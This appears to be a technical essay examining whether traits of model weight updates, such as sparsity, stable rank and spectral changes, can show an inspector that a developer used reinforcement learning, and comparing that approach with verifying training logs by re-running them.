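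JustRL's singular values changed far more than its update size would suggest. This RL run changed the singular values more than ten times as much as either SFT run did. An update that scaled a whole matrix by a constant factor would have a ratio of 100%, so part of JustRL's update may be a slight rescaling.

Six runs from one small model cannot establish a general rule, and none of the SFT updates among them is as small as DeepScaleR's.

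### Twelve training chains

*GRRR* looks for differences between SFT and RL in a wider collection of models. It covers 12 training chains, each consisting of a base model and the models that developers derived from it, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The paper rewrites each update in terms of the original matrix's own directions:

$$P=U_0^{\top}\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

This splits the update into three parts. The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing directions, which the paper calls reshaping. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions, which it calls rotation. A non-square matrix can also change in ways that none of its original pairs of directions can express, which it calls routing. For the small matrix, adding 0.1 to every entry is pure reshaping, and the update that turned the principal direction is pure rotation.

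The singular values hardly changed under either method. The cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training was at least 0.9999 on average for every update. The few largest singular values dominate this measure, so it can miss changes in the smaller ones. The paper therefore also reports the biggest change in any singular value as a percentage of the largest singular value. Averaged across a model's matrices, this change was at most 0.03% for RL and preference training after SFT, and ranged from 0.04% to 8.6% for SFT.

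Again, the differences vary with the size of the update. The smallest SFT update, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had a relative size of 0.6% and a biggest change of 0.04%, close to the 0.7% and 0.03% for the DPO update in Zephyr. Two RL updates in the collection appear as large as some SFT updates, at about 8%, but the choice of starting checkpoint may have inflated their measured size.

Preserved spectra are common in post-training generally. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight matrix by how quickly its largest squared singular values fall off. Tulu 3, which developers made from Llama 3.1 with SFT and later stages, has almost the same curve as Llama 3.1, while Llama 2's is clearly different. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely fixes the spectrum's shape. They use that shape to identify which base model a released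 model came from, which would not work if SFT routinely distorted it. Their measure ignores overall scale and may miss small changes, but their results weigh against treating a preserved spectrum as a sign of RL.

Dividing an update into reshaping, rotation and routing does not cleanly separate SFT from RL and preference training either. Reshaping made up at most 1.1% of the update's energy in nine of the eleven SFT stages and in all but one of the RL and preference stages. It reached 15% and 20% in two models that had gone through heavy distillation by SFT. A large reshaping share might therefore indicate intensive SFT, but a small share is consistent with any of these methods.

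The other two shares depend mainly on the shapes of the matrices. In DeepSeekMath, about 73% of the energy was in rotation and 26% in routing, for both SFT and RL. Each layer of that model has four square matrices and three with sides of 4,096 and 11,008, so a random update would give about 73% and 27%. The split therefore reflects the model's architecture and is almost no evidence of how the model was trained. It also doesn't distinguish strong directions from weak ones, so it isn't a direct test of whether RL avoids the principal ones.

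To test which parts of an update matter for performance, the paper also removed the reshaping part from 25 updates that had improved maths scores. In 24 cases, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update. The exception was the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which was made by SFT on a much larger model's answers. Its score fell from 49.2% to 28.9%, and it began to reconsider its answers endlessly, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. Removing a random component of the same size lowered its score by only 5 points, so the reshaping part was important to this model's performance.

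After RL, rotation alone and routing alone usually gave similar scores, while after SFT one was often much better than the other. The two groups of models overlapped too much to tell from this difference whether a particular model had been trained with RL or SFT.

### Changes in direction during a run

How an update changes during training may distinguish the methods better than its final state. Shen and colleagues measured the stable rank of the accumulated update at successive checkpoints. It rose during SFT, fell during RL and stayed within a narrow band during on-policy distillation. Distillation ended with about the same stable rank as RL even though its update was much larger, so small size alone does not explain the low rank.

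The distillation update also settled early. At the first checkpoint they measured, its 16 strongest input directions already matched the final ones closely, whereas those of SFT and RL approached their final positions more gradually. Shen and colleagues then took the 16 directions from about a fifth of the way through training and removed the rest of every later gradient:

$$g\;\leftarrow\; g\,V_{16}V_{16}^{\top}$$

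Distillation worked as well as before, while SFT got worse. They did not report the same test for RL.

The training signal influenced this path more than the source of the text did. The stable rank followed nearly the same path when the answers were off-policy, and when training used only a random quarter of the tokens. Mixing in the reward signal from RL changed the path once the teacher's share of the signal became small.

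Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast in models with 1.5 billion weights. Median stable rank rose from 14.9 to 27.6 during SFT and stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 during on-policy distillation, although the two runs used different data and training schedules. In both studies, SFT also had a higher peak learning rate than distillation. In LoRA experiments by Liu and colleagues, effective rank fell during SFT at the lowest learning rates, so a rising rank may be a sign of larger steps rather than imitation. An inspector would also need several checkpoints from the same run to use the change in rank as evidence.

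## Which checkpoints are compared

Sparsity, overlap, effective rank and avoidance of the principal directions all describe the difference between two checkpoints. Choosing a different "before" checkpoint can change all four, even if the final model is the same. If the comparison doesn't start from the checkpoint where RL began, an RL stage that left most weights unchanged can look like heavy SFT.

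### What an inspector may hold

Ideally, the inspector has checkpoints saved immediately before and after the disputed stage, so the update contains only the changes from that stage. The two surveys of released models relied on such pairs. The inspector would still need a way to confirm that the "before" checkpoint is what the company says it is.

Even closely spaced checkpoints can span more than one kind of training. OLMo 2 7B has released checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and RL. *GRRR* reports that the update from SFT to the end of DPO and the update from SFT to the end of RL were each about 0.2% of the size of the weights, with stable ranks of 20.4 and 21.7. Someone who compared only the SFT and final checkpoints would probably be measuring mostly DPO.

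Outsiders often have access to only a public base model and the finished model. The difference between their weights is the sum of all the updates the developer made after pretraining.

An inspector who has only the final model cannot measure how the weights changed, and the final matrices reveal little by themselves. In *GRRR*, the average stable rank of the base models' matrices ranged from about 110 to 183. SFT changed it by at most 3.2%, and later RL or preference training by at most 0.05%, so the variation between base models is much larger than any effect of RL. The inspector might still identify the base model from the shape of the spectrum, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did. If that base model is public, the inspector can compare it with the final model.

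### How SFT hides the RL that follows it

That comparison mostly measures SFT if the developer ran SFT before RL. Across the training chains in *GRRR*, the RL or preference step was 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the combined update. Its energy (squared size) was therefore between less than 0.002% and about 3% of the combined update's energy.

In each of these chains in *GRRR*, the RL update had a much lower stable rank than the SFT update, but the combined update had almost exactly the same stable rank as the SFT update.

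| Final model | SFT alone | RL alone | Base to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 82.3 | 11.3 | 82.3 |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | 277.5 | 89.4 | 277.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.4 | 18.3 | 64.5 |
| Eurus-2 7B | 59.5 | 10.8 | 59.5 |
| MiMo 7B | 382.1 | 69.3 | 382.1 |

Comparing the base and final models works much better when no SFT came before RL. Developers also applied RL directly to the base models of Eurus-2 and MiMo, and those updates had stable ranks of 6.6 and 28.1. A low stable rank does not prove that a developer used RL, because two of the lighter SFT updates in *GRRR* had stable ranks of 10.7 and 19.7.

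DeepScaleR shows how SFT hides the sparsity of an RL update. Its developers applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues found that distillation left 2.8% of the weights unchanged and that the RL stage left 53.8% unchanged. A weight in DeepScaleR can match the original base model only if neither stage changed it or if RL exactly reversed the change from distillation. The first group is at most 2.8% of the weights, and the second should be tiny because the RL update was nearly 200 times smaller than the distillation update. Comparing the base model with DeepScaleR would therefore show roughly 3% of the weights unchanged at most.

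If the two stages had left weights unchanged independently of each other, the share unchanged by both would be 2.8% of 53.8%, or 1.5%. The true share is probably between 1.5% and 2.8%, since large weights are more likely to stay unchanged in both stages. At any value in that range, the combined update looks like ordinary SFT. The upper limit is lower for Klear-Reasoner, where SFT left only 0.6% of the weights unchanged.

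The other traits disappear for the same reason. When nearly every weight has changed, the overlap with the weights changed in another run cannot be far above chance. Most of the rotation of the principal directions also comes from SFT.

A sparse difference between the base and final models would be more informative than a dense one. If 80% of the weights still match the base model, no stage can have changed many more than 20% of them, unless a later stage reversed the changes. That would make a heavy SFT stage unlikely. A dense difference gives almost no information about whether RL came after SFT.

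The DeepScaleR calculation also depends on choosing the right base model. Zhu and colleagues call it "Qwen-1.5B", while *GRRR* uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version that Qwen had trained further on maths. Wu and colleagues found that only 2.3% of the weights matched between the general and maths versions of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, so measuring from the wrong version could make almost any later update look dense. The conclusion about DeepScaleR probably holds with either base model, because the distillation update measured from the maths version was still 19% of the size of the weights, large enough to change nearly all of them.

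### Two models with disputed starting points

Published studies disagree about the starting points of two other RL models. Qwen released its third-generation models in pairs. Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base have had only pretraining, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B have also been through Qwen's own post-training.

| Trained model | Reference in *GRRR* | Reference in Zhu and colleagues | Update size in *GRRR* |
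|---|---|---|---|
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B, RL | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 8.25% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B, SFT | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 8.4% |
| SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B, RL | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% |

These two RL updates look about 16 to 80 times larger than the other four RL updates that *GRRR* measured from a base model, which were between 0.1% and 0.5% of the size of the weights. The SFT and RL updates for UniReason also look nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.982 between their rotation parts. *GRRR* concludes that the choice between SFT and RL has almost no effect on the direction of an update when the data and the amount of training are matched, but a wrong reference checkpoint could produce the same result.

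*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen3-14B-Base separately with SFT and RL to produce the UniReason models. However, its introduction calls the starting model "Qwen3-14B", and the descriptions published with the models also disagree. ReasoningTransferability's *UniReason Qwen3 14B think SFT* (2025) lists Qwen3-14B-Base as the base model, while its *UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL* lists "qwen3-14b". This may be why *GRRR* used the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B.

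The weights also suggest that training started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights were identical to that model's. If the weights had moved by 8.25% of their size, as *GRRR* reports, only about 2% would still have the same bf16 value, assuming the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A match of 68.3% is therefore very unlikely unless training started from the base version.

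The RL run was also too short to produce such a large update. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, with batches of 512 questions split into mini-batches of 128. If mini-batch size was measured in questions rather than answers, the optimiser made about 560 updates. A weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every update would have moved 0.00056 in total. An 8.25% update to weights with a typical size of 0.02 would typically move them by about 0.00165, roughly three times as far.

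The similarity between the SFT and RL updates also has a simple explanation. Let $D$ be the difference between Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-14B, and let $R$ and $S$ be the true RL and SFT updates from the base version. Measured from Qwen3-14B, the two updates become $D+R$ and $D+S$, so both contain the same large difference. If $R$ is negligible and $S$ is orthogonal to $D$, the cosine similarity between them is

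$$\frac{\lVert D\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert D\rVert^2+\lVert S\rVert^2}}\approx\frac{0.0825}{0.084}\approx 0.982$$

This matches the value in *GRRR* to three digits, though partly by luck, because the reported cosine is a median over matrices and covers only the rotation part. By the same calculation, the true SFT update is about 1.6% of the size of the weights, within the range of the other SFT updates in the collection.

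The accuracy figures in *GRRR* are harder to interpret. The reference model averages 17.2% on five maths tests, a score that looks more like a base model's than a post-trained one's. But keeping only the reshaping part of UniReason's RL update, about 1% of the update's energy, gave a model that scored 75.1%, well above the full RL model's 66.5%. This result would make more sense if the reference were already a strong reasoning model.

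For SkyRL, the error seems to be the opposite. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a web-research agent from Qwen3-8B. They also used Qwen3-8B "in thinking mode" to judge the difficulty of the training problems, which suggests that they meant the post-trained version by that name. The agent is presumably SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B, which is listed among the models of NovaSky, the group behind the project. Its update would include all of Qwen's own post-training if it were measured from Qwen3-8B-Base.

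Wrong references are therefore the most likely explanation for both sets of figures, although only the original files could confirm this. For UniReason, the RL update is far sparser than the SFT update when both are measured from Qwen3-14B-Base, but the two look almost the same when measured from Qwen3-14B.

An inspector could avoid this mistake by comparing the final model with several candidate starting points. The true starting point should usually give the smallest difference. If even the closest candidate gives a large, dense difference, the developer may have used heavy SFT, or the true starting point may not be among the candidates.

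### What later processing does to the traits

Developers may also change a model after RL, before an inspector receives it. The table gives the likely effects, assuming the inspector compares the processed model with the checkpoint from just before RL. The entry marked "measured" comes from a direct comparison, and the others are expectations based on how each process works.

| Processing after RL | Update sparsity | Overlap with other RL runs | Effective rank | Avoidance of principal weights |
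|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy SFT | Falls to the SFT level | Falls close to chance | Rises to the SFT level | Mostly disappears |
| Averaging with another RL model | Falls somewhat | Stays above chance | Rises | Remains |
| Rounding 32-bit weights to bf16 | Rises (measured) | Becomes visible | Strong directions survive, with added noise | Becomes stronger |
| Converting only the final model to 8 bits | Falls close to zero | Falls to chance | Becomes close to that of noise | Disappears |

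**Later SFT.** The order of the stages makes little difference to the arithmetic. If a developer ran RL first and then SFT as heavy as DeepSeek's distillation, at most about 3% of the weights would match the starting model. A short SFT run at a low learning rate would hide much less of the RL update's sparsity. The later SFT doesn't matter if the inspector also has a checkpoint from the end of RL.

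**Merging.** Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models, often by averaging them. Wu and colleagues studied the merging of DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, which were both trained from the same DeepSeek model. Training left 77.4% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder. Because the changes overlapped heavily, 66.1% of the weights were unchanged in both, compared with the 54% expected if the changes had been independent. A simple average of the two models should therefore leave at least 66% of the weights unchanged. The figure could be higher because averaging halves any change found in only one model, and rounding may then remove it.

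Averaging would probably have a greater effect on rank. If the two updates are the same size and lie in different directions, the strongest direction's share of the energy halves, so the stable rank doubles. Averaging an RL model with a model trained by heavy SFT should instead give a dense update, because SFT alone changes most of the weights.

Merging can also make SFT updates look sparse. The DARE method randomly discards part of each update and enlarges the rest to compensate. Wu and colleagues used it to merge two 7-billion-weight SFT models, discarding 90% of each model's update first. Fine-tuning had left only 3.2% and 21.8% of the starting model's weights unchanged in these two models, but about 83% should be unchanged in the merged model, which is typical of RL. The merged model scored 95.5% on GSM8K, compared with 86.8% and 86.2% for the original two. The surviving changes would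 be about five times their original size, which might reveal that DARE had been used.

**Number formats.** Rounding from 32 bits to bf16 makes an update look much sparser. In *SparseRL-Sync*, each RL update changed nearly all of the 32-bit weights but fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights. Converting bf16 weights to 32 bits doesn't change how sparse the update looks, because the 32-bit format can represent every bf16 value exactly.

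Developers often compress finished models further, for example to 8-bit integers with a separate scale for each matrix row. If the largest weight in a row is 0.08, the available values are about 0.0006 apart. The typical rounding error is about 0.00018, roughly 13 times the typical change that RL made in DeepScaleR. Comparing the compressed model with a bf16 reference would therefore mostly measure rounding error.

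Compressing the reference in the same way would remove most of these errors, but it would also make SFT look as sparse as RL often does in bf16. With the scales held fixed, an RL update the size of DeepScaleR's would leave about 98% of the compressed weights unchanged, and the SFT update that Yu and colleagues measured on DeepScaleR's answers would leave about 79% unchanged.

A developer who trains with LoRA can merge the finished adapter into the original matrices and release an ordinary-looking model. The update should then have a low stable rank after either SFT or RL, if it is large compared with the rounding errors.

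The effect of LoRA adapters on sparsity depends on the size of the update and on which matrices have adapters. In the LoRA runs by Kejian Zhu and colleagues, SFT visibly changed far more of the weights than RL did. But some developers add adapters only to the attention matrices. In a model with the same matrix shapes as DeepSeekMath, this would leave two thirds of the weights in each layer's main matrices exactly unchanged, even after heavy SFT. The changes would also overlap strongly with those of any other run that adapted the same matrices. Completely unchanged matrices would therefore suggest that the developer used an adapter or froze part of the model, not that they used RL.

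## Whether the traits are evidence of reinforcement learning

To use these traits as evidence, an inspector needs an argument that leads from a pattern in the weights to a conclusion about how the developer trained the model. It has five premises:

1. RL reliably leaves the traits.
2. Training without RL rarely leaves them.
3. The inspector can measure them.
4. They remain when the developer has a reason to hide RL.
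5. Researchers know how often the test gives a wrong answer.

The inspector might use the traits to support a charge of undeclared RL if other kinds of training rarely produce them. Their absence might clear the developer if RL nearly always produces them.

### The case for the argument

The survey by Zhu and colleagues is the best support for the argument. RL left at least 36.3% of the weights unchanged in all 12 RL pairs, and SFT left at most 18.8% unchanged in all three SFT pairs. Any cut-off between 19% and 36% therefore separates the RL pairs from the SFT pairs. If sparsity were unrelated to the training method, there would be a 1 in 455 chance that the three SFT pairs were the three least sparse. The survey by Mukherjee and colleagues had a similarly clear gap.

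There is also reason to expect the pattern to continue. Miahi and Belilovsky found instability at higher learning rates, so developers have an incentive to keep RL at rates that usually produce sparse updates.

The learning rate may not be the whole explanation either. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did at the same learning rate and with the same amount of data. Discarding part of the update clearly lowered performance for RL but made little difference for SFT. The comparison measures the size of the changes, not the share of unchanged weights, and the runs may have had different numbers of training steps despite using the same amount of data. Still, the result agrees with the finding by Shen and colleagues that RL gave a sparser update than on-policy distillation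 at the same learning rate.

Liu and colleagues found another contrast in their matched LoRA runs, this time in how quickly the update's directions turn during training. If the columns of $U_s$ and $U_t$ are the $r$ output directions of the adapter's update at steps $s$ and $t$, the overlap between them is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_s^{\top}U_t\rVert^2$$

where the squared length is the sum of the squared entries. An overlap of 1 means that the update still uses the same output directions, and 0 means that it has replaced them all. At small learning rates, overlap with an early checkpoint fell much faster under GRPO than under SFT. The gap narrowed as the learning rate rose.

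This contrast is promising because it is largest at low learning rates, where SFT is most likely to produce a sparse update that looks like RL's. Liu and colleagues again trace it to GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward. However, an inspector would need several checkpoints from the run, and nobody has shown that the contrast also appears when developers train all of a model's weights. It also depends on which of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero, because starting the other one at zero moves the faster turning to the input directions.

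### How little fifteen pairs settle

A perfect score on three SFT pairs is weak evidence that the rule would rarely lead to false accusations against developers. If the false positive rate is $f$, the chance of classifying all three correctly is $(1-f)^3$. This is still 5% when $f$ is 63%, so at 95% confidence $f$ could be as high as 63%. By the same calculation for the 12 RL pairs, the rule could miss up to 22% of RL stages.

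It would take 59 SFT pairs without an error to show that the false positive rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. These numbers hold only if the pairs are an independent random sample and the cut-off was fixed in advance. In the survey, five of the 12 RL models share a starting point, all 15 pairs come from developers who chose to publish them, and the cut-off was chosen after looking at the results.

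A cut-off of 20% would misclassify Satori-SFT-7B, a published SFT model that kept 21.8% of its weights unchanged in the survey by Wu and colleagues, although their more lenient tolerance may have raised the figure. More seriously, no cut-off can classify both MiniMath and JustRL correctly, because MiniMath kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged after SFT, while JustRL, trained with RL from the same starting point, kept only 34.7%.

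### The premises and the evidence

With current practice, RL usually leaves the traits in released bf16 checkpoints. Exceptions include JustRL and any comparison of full 32-bit weights, where nearly every weight changes. The number of exceptions among long runs is unknown.

Training without RL can also produce the traits, and the assumption that it rarely does is the weakest premise in treating them as evidence of RL. On-policy distillation gave sparse updates in the models that Yu and colleagues measured, and so did SFT on a model's own accepted answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that a low learning rate was enough to make updates sparse, even when a teacher wrote the text. Preference optimisation often has the same result, but this is a false positive only if the declaration does not count preference optimisation as RL.

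The other traits do not support this premise either. Nobody has measured how much the masks of separate SFT runs overlap. SFT and DPO can both produce updates of low effective rank, and how much an update avoids the principal weights correlates more closely with its size than with the training method.

An inspector can easily measure the traits with checkpoints from immediately before and after the disputed stage. If the inspector has only the base and final models, changes from earlier SFT can obscure the RL update. Comparing against the wrong reference checkpoint can also make a sparse update look dense.

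As for a developer with something to hide, the developer chooses the settings that shape the traits, so their absence clears nobody.

### From a trait to a probability

Even a fairly good test can leave an inspector with a weak conclusion. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a training stage used RL once the inspector has found a trait in it:

$$P(\text{RL}\mid\text{trait})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

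Here $p$ is the probability, before looking at the weights, that a training stage used RL, $s$ is the share of RL stages that show the trait, and $f$ is the share of other stages that show it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an inspector examines 1,000 training stages that developers declared free of RL, and 200 of the declarations are false. If the trait appears in 95% of the 200 stages that used RL and 10% of the 800 that did not, then 190 stages with RL and 80 without it show the trait. A stage that shows the trait therefore has a 190 in 270 chance, or about 70%, of having used RL.

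If half of the non-RL stages show the trait, the number of false positives rises from 80 to 400, and the chance that a stage with the trait used RL falls to 32%. The three SFT pairs in the survey cannot rule out a false positive rate of 63%, which would lower that chance to 27%, only slightly above the inspector's starting estimate of 20%.

The starting probability of RL matters as much as the quality of the test. If 5% of the declarations were false, finding a trait with a 10% false positive rate would raise the chance of RL to only 33%. An inspector who screens many honest developers should therefore expect most positive results to be false, even with a test much better than any demonstrated so far.

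Combining several traits makes the evidence much stronger only if their errors are independent. In the example with a 10% false positive rate, finding one trait multiplies the odds of RL by 9.5 and raises the chance of RL from 20% to 70%. Three independent traits of the same quality would multiply the odds by about 857 and raise the chance to 99.5%. But small steps and bf16 rounding can together produce sparsity, overlap between runs and avoidance of the principal weights. If one cause produces all three in the same stages, finding the second and third adds no evidence, and the chance of RL stays at 70%. An inspector who treated the traits as independent would wrongly put it at 99.5%.

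### Which questions the traits can answer

"Did the developer use RL?" is only one of several questions an inspector might have. The answers can come apart, as the table shows.

| Question | What the traits indicate |
|---|---|
| Was the training light or heavy? | A good deal, if the reference checkpoint is right |
| Was it RL or imitation? | Something, mostly because RL is usually lighter |
| Did the model train on its own text? | Very little |
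| Did RL train an agent or, say, a maths model? | Almost nothing |

The traits are most useful as evidence of how far training moved the weights, but sparsity measures this imperfectly because it also depends on the number format and optimiser. The size of the update relative to the original weights is a more direct measure, and an inspector can compute it from the same two checkpoints.

An inspector could therefore use the traits to check the training settings a developer declared, rather than to detect RL. Suppose a developer declares more than 5,000 steps of SFT at a learning rate that starts at 0.00001. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a run like this left about 8% of the weights unchanged. If 80% were unchanged in the inspector's checkpoints, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy, whether or not RL was involved. The inspector could run a short part of the declared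 training to estimate what the update should look like.

Methods on the border between RL and imitation are particularly hard to classify from their weight updates. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, used LoRA to train one 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with several methods on the same stored answers, which a larger model had written. SFT on all the answers, training on only the correct ones, and weighting the answers by their reward gave updates with cosine similarities of at least 0.967, so using a reward to select or weight stored text barely changed the direction of the update.

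An update whose cosine similarity to an SFT update is near zero did not necessarily come from on-policy RL, because a different random seed can have the same effect. In experiments by Nikolich and colleagues, the similarity to the SFT update was about 0.74 for a version of GRPO that used the stored answers and 0.025 for GRPO on the model's own fresh answers. But when they repeated SFT with a different seed, the two SFT updates had a similarity of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, because each adapter started from different random values.

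The GRPO run shared its seed with the SFT run, so a new seed does not explain that result. The learning rate might explain part of it, since a tenfold change reduced the similarity between two SFT updates to about 0.55. The paper gives the rate for the on-policy run as 0.000001 in one place and 0.00001 in another, compared with 0.000005 for SFT.

Sparsity is a poor guide to whether a model trained on its own text, because the source of the text had little effect on sparsity in the controlled distillation experiments.

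The traits are no better at showing whether a model was trained as an agent, which may be what the inspector cares about most. Agents trained with RL had the same pattern as maths models, and a household agent trained by on-policy distillation also had a sparse update. The inspector would learn more from the training tasks and rewards.

Even a perfect RL detector would have limited value, because RL is so common that a positive result would cover many models that nobody regards as especially dangerous. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses secure training records that could in principle reveal whether a developer used RL, but comments that this fact alone "may not be very useful".

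### A signature of SFT in activations

An inspector could also look at how the weights affect activations, the numbers each layer produces as a model processes text. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026), Chen, Le and colleagues compared the activations of models before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a small number of features. They ran 500 pieces of general text through each model and recorded which pairs of features, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer, tended to be active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest of these links and measured how much the set of links differed between models, on a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 1 (no links in common).

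The main safeguard was to repeat the training. If two runs of the same recipe differ from each other as much as either differs from the starting model, the measurement cannot separate the effect of training from run-to-run variation.

| Model and training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.062 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022 to 0.026 | 0.044 to 0.045 |
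| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 |

SFT moved both models clearly further from their starting points than repeated runs differed from one another. The DPO result was borderline, and the GRPO models were no further from the starting model than from one another. But GRPO had taught the model its task, calling software functions correctly, so Chen and colleagues describe the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, which doesn't show that there was none. This comparison could also miss a change common to all the GRPO runs.

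An inspector might be able to use this signature to test for SFT, but it would not reveal whether RL came afterwards. A missing signature would be consistent with RL, DPO, very light SFT or no training. Like the traits in the weights, the signature may also partly reflect the amount of change. The SFT runs had a learning rate ten times that of the DPO runs, and they used only 900 examples of one narrow task. They also trained small adapters, while the GRPO runs trained every weight.

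In the same paper, a few features of the GRPO model received a very large share of the links' total strength, but the starting model had the same concentration before any of this training. Earlier work had treated such concentration as a sign of RL, so someone who inspected only the final model would have mistaken a property of the base model for a trace of RL.

### The missing classifier

Searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no published method with measured error rates for determining from two checkpoints whether RL took place between them. The closest tools address related problems.

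*WARP* (2026) describes a method that estimates the mixture of fine-tuning data from a model's weights. It does better than several simpler methods, and it still works when its reference models were trained for shorter or longer than usual. This shows that some information about training can be recovered from weights, but the method estimates what data a developer used, not whether the training used a reward.

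*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a detector for finding which problems a developer used for RL, for instance to check whether they included a public test. Many older detection methods look for text to which the model gives an unusually high probability, since pretraining and SFT both raise the probability of their training text. These methods work poorly for RL, which rewards good answers without directly training the model to reproduce a given text. The new detector assumes that RL happened, however, and does not test for it.

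### Checking a training log instead

If the developer cooperates, an inspector can repeat part of the training, which is much better evidence of the method than the traits of the weight updates. The developer provides a log with the code, data, settings and regular checkpoints. The inspector repeats the declared training from one checkpoint and sees whether it produces the next. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this can verify practically all the properties of a training run, because the developer gives the whole record to a data centre that both sides trust.

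The result won't match exactly, since small hardware differences make even two correct runs of the same training diverge slightly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats re-running as the standard for judging a suspicious segment, but notes that re-running every segment takes too much computation. Checking a random sample takes less. If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 59 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If only one in a thousand is false, the chance is about 6%.

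*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this gap by recording every update. The software computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each training step and adds it to a signed log. The fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, so an undeclared change between steps would cause a mismatch. The verifier also replays a random sample of steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. On a language model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The guarantee holds only if the developer cannot tamper with the component that signs the log.

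Baker and colleagues point out that the inspector must also read the code, because a program described as training could overwrite the weights with values hidden in its data, and re-running it would reproduce the declared checkpoints perfectly. One safeguard they discuss, apparently a random order for the training data, does not work when a model generates its data during training, as in on-policy RL. The safeguard should be available here, because a developer who declares that it used only SFT has declared a fixed dataset.

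At least one log-checking system has published error rates, which the traits do not have. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, 2026) combines statistics about the gradients at each step with re-runs of random segments. In tests on three small networks, it rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of bad runs it caught, was between 0.906 and 0.976. The networks had at most 500,000 weights, so these figures may not apply to language models.

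Nguyen found that none of the statistical detectors rated fabricated runs as more suspicious than honest ones when the fabricated runs replayed genuine statistics. Catching them required re-running the training, which tests whether the declared procedure produces the weights.

An inspector can measure the traits after training, without a log and with very little computation. They could help the inspector decide which checkpoints to examine more closely, but they are a poor substitute for a log where one exists.

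### A test that could supply the error rates

Testing whether RL itself leaves a recognisable trace would require runs that differ as little as possible apart from the training method. They should start from the same checkpoint and use the same questions, optimiser, batch size, learning rate, number of steps and number format. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the best example so far. It moves from SFT to GRPO in four stages, changing only part of the method each time. Two more kinds of run would check for the most likely false positives.

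| Run | Text | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supplied answers | Imitate every answer |
| Filtered imitation | Model's own stored answers | Imitate the correct ones |
| Filtered imitation with subtraction | The same stored answers | Reward minus group average |
| GRPO | Model's own fresh answers | Reward minus group average |
| On-policy distillation | Model's own fresh answers | Teacher's probabilities |
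| DPO | Stored pairs of answers | Preference for one answer |

Liu and colleagues trained adapters, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with all the weights free to change. The learning rates should cover the range in which GRPO is stable, up to about 0.000005. Researchers should save the 32-bit weights to see which differences exist before rounding, and round every copy to bf16 in the same way.

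The same training settings can still produce updates of very different sizes, so a second comparison should pair checkpoints by update size. Researchers could then compare stable rank, use masks with the same number of weights, and check whether principal weights move less than other weights of the same magnitude. If RL and SFT still differed, the difference could not be caused by how far the weights had moved. If filtered imitation that also subtracts the average reward produced the same traits as GRPO, the traits would come from that subtraction and not from fresh sampling.

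Each run needs several repetitions with different seeds. Chen and colleagues prove a useful limit on what repetition can establish. Suppose training had no effect beyond ordinary variation, so that the starting model was like one more run. With $k$ repeated runs, any of the $k+1$ models could then be the odd one out, and the evidence against chance can be no stronger than

$$p=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

however large the measured difference is. Reaching the usual 5% level therefore takes 19 runs. Comparing two recipes with each other is cheaper. If four runs of one recipe all score higher or all score lower than four runs of another, the probability of that by chance is at most 1 in 35.

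Matched runs would show whether RL leaves a trace, but not the error rates an inspector should expect, because real developers do not match their settings. Those rates depend on how often ordinary SFT uses low learning rates, how often distillation replaces RL, and how long RL runs last. Measuring them would require a second collection of checkpoints with known histories and a realistic mix of methods. Researchers would fix the classifier and its cut-off using some model families, then test it on others without knowing how each model was trained. At least 59 of the training stages in the test set should be free of RL, and these should come from many starting models, because 59 SFT runs from one model would establish the false positive rate only for that model.
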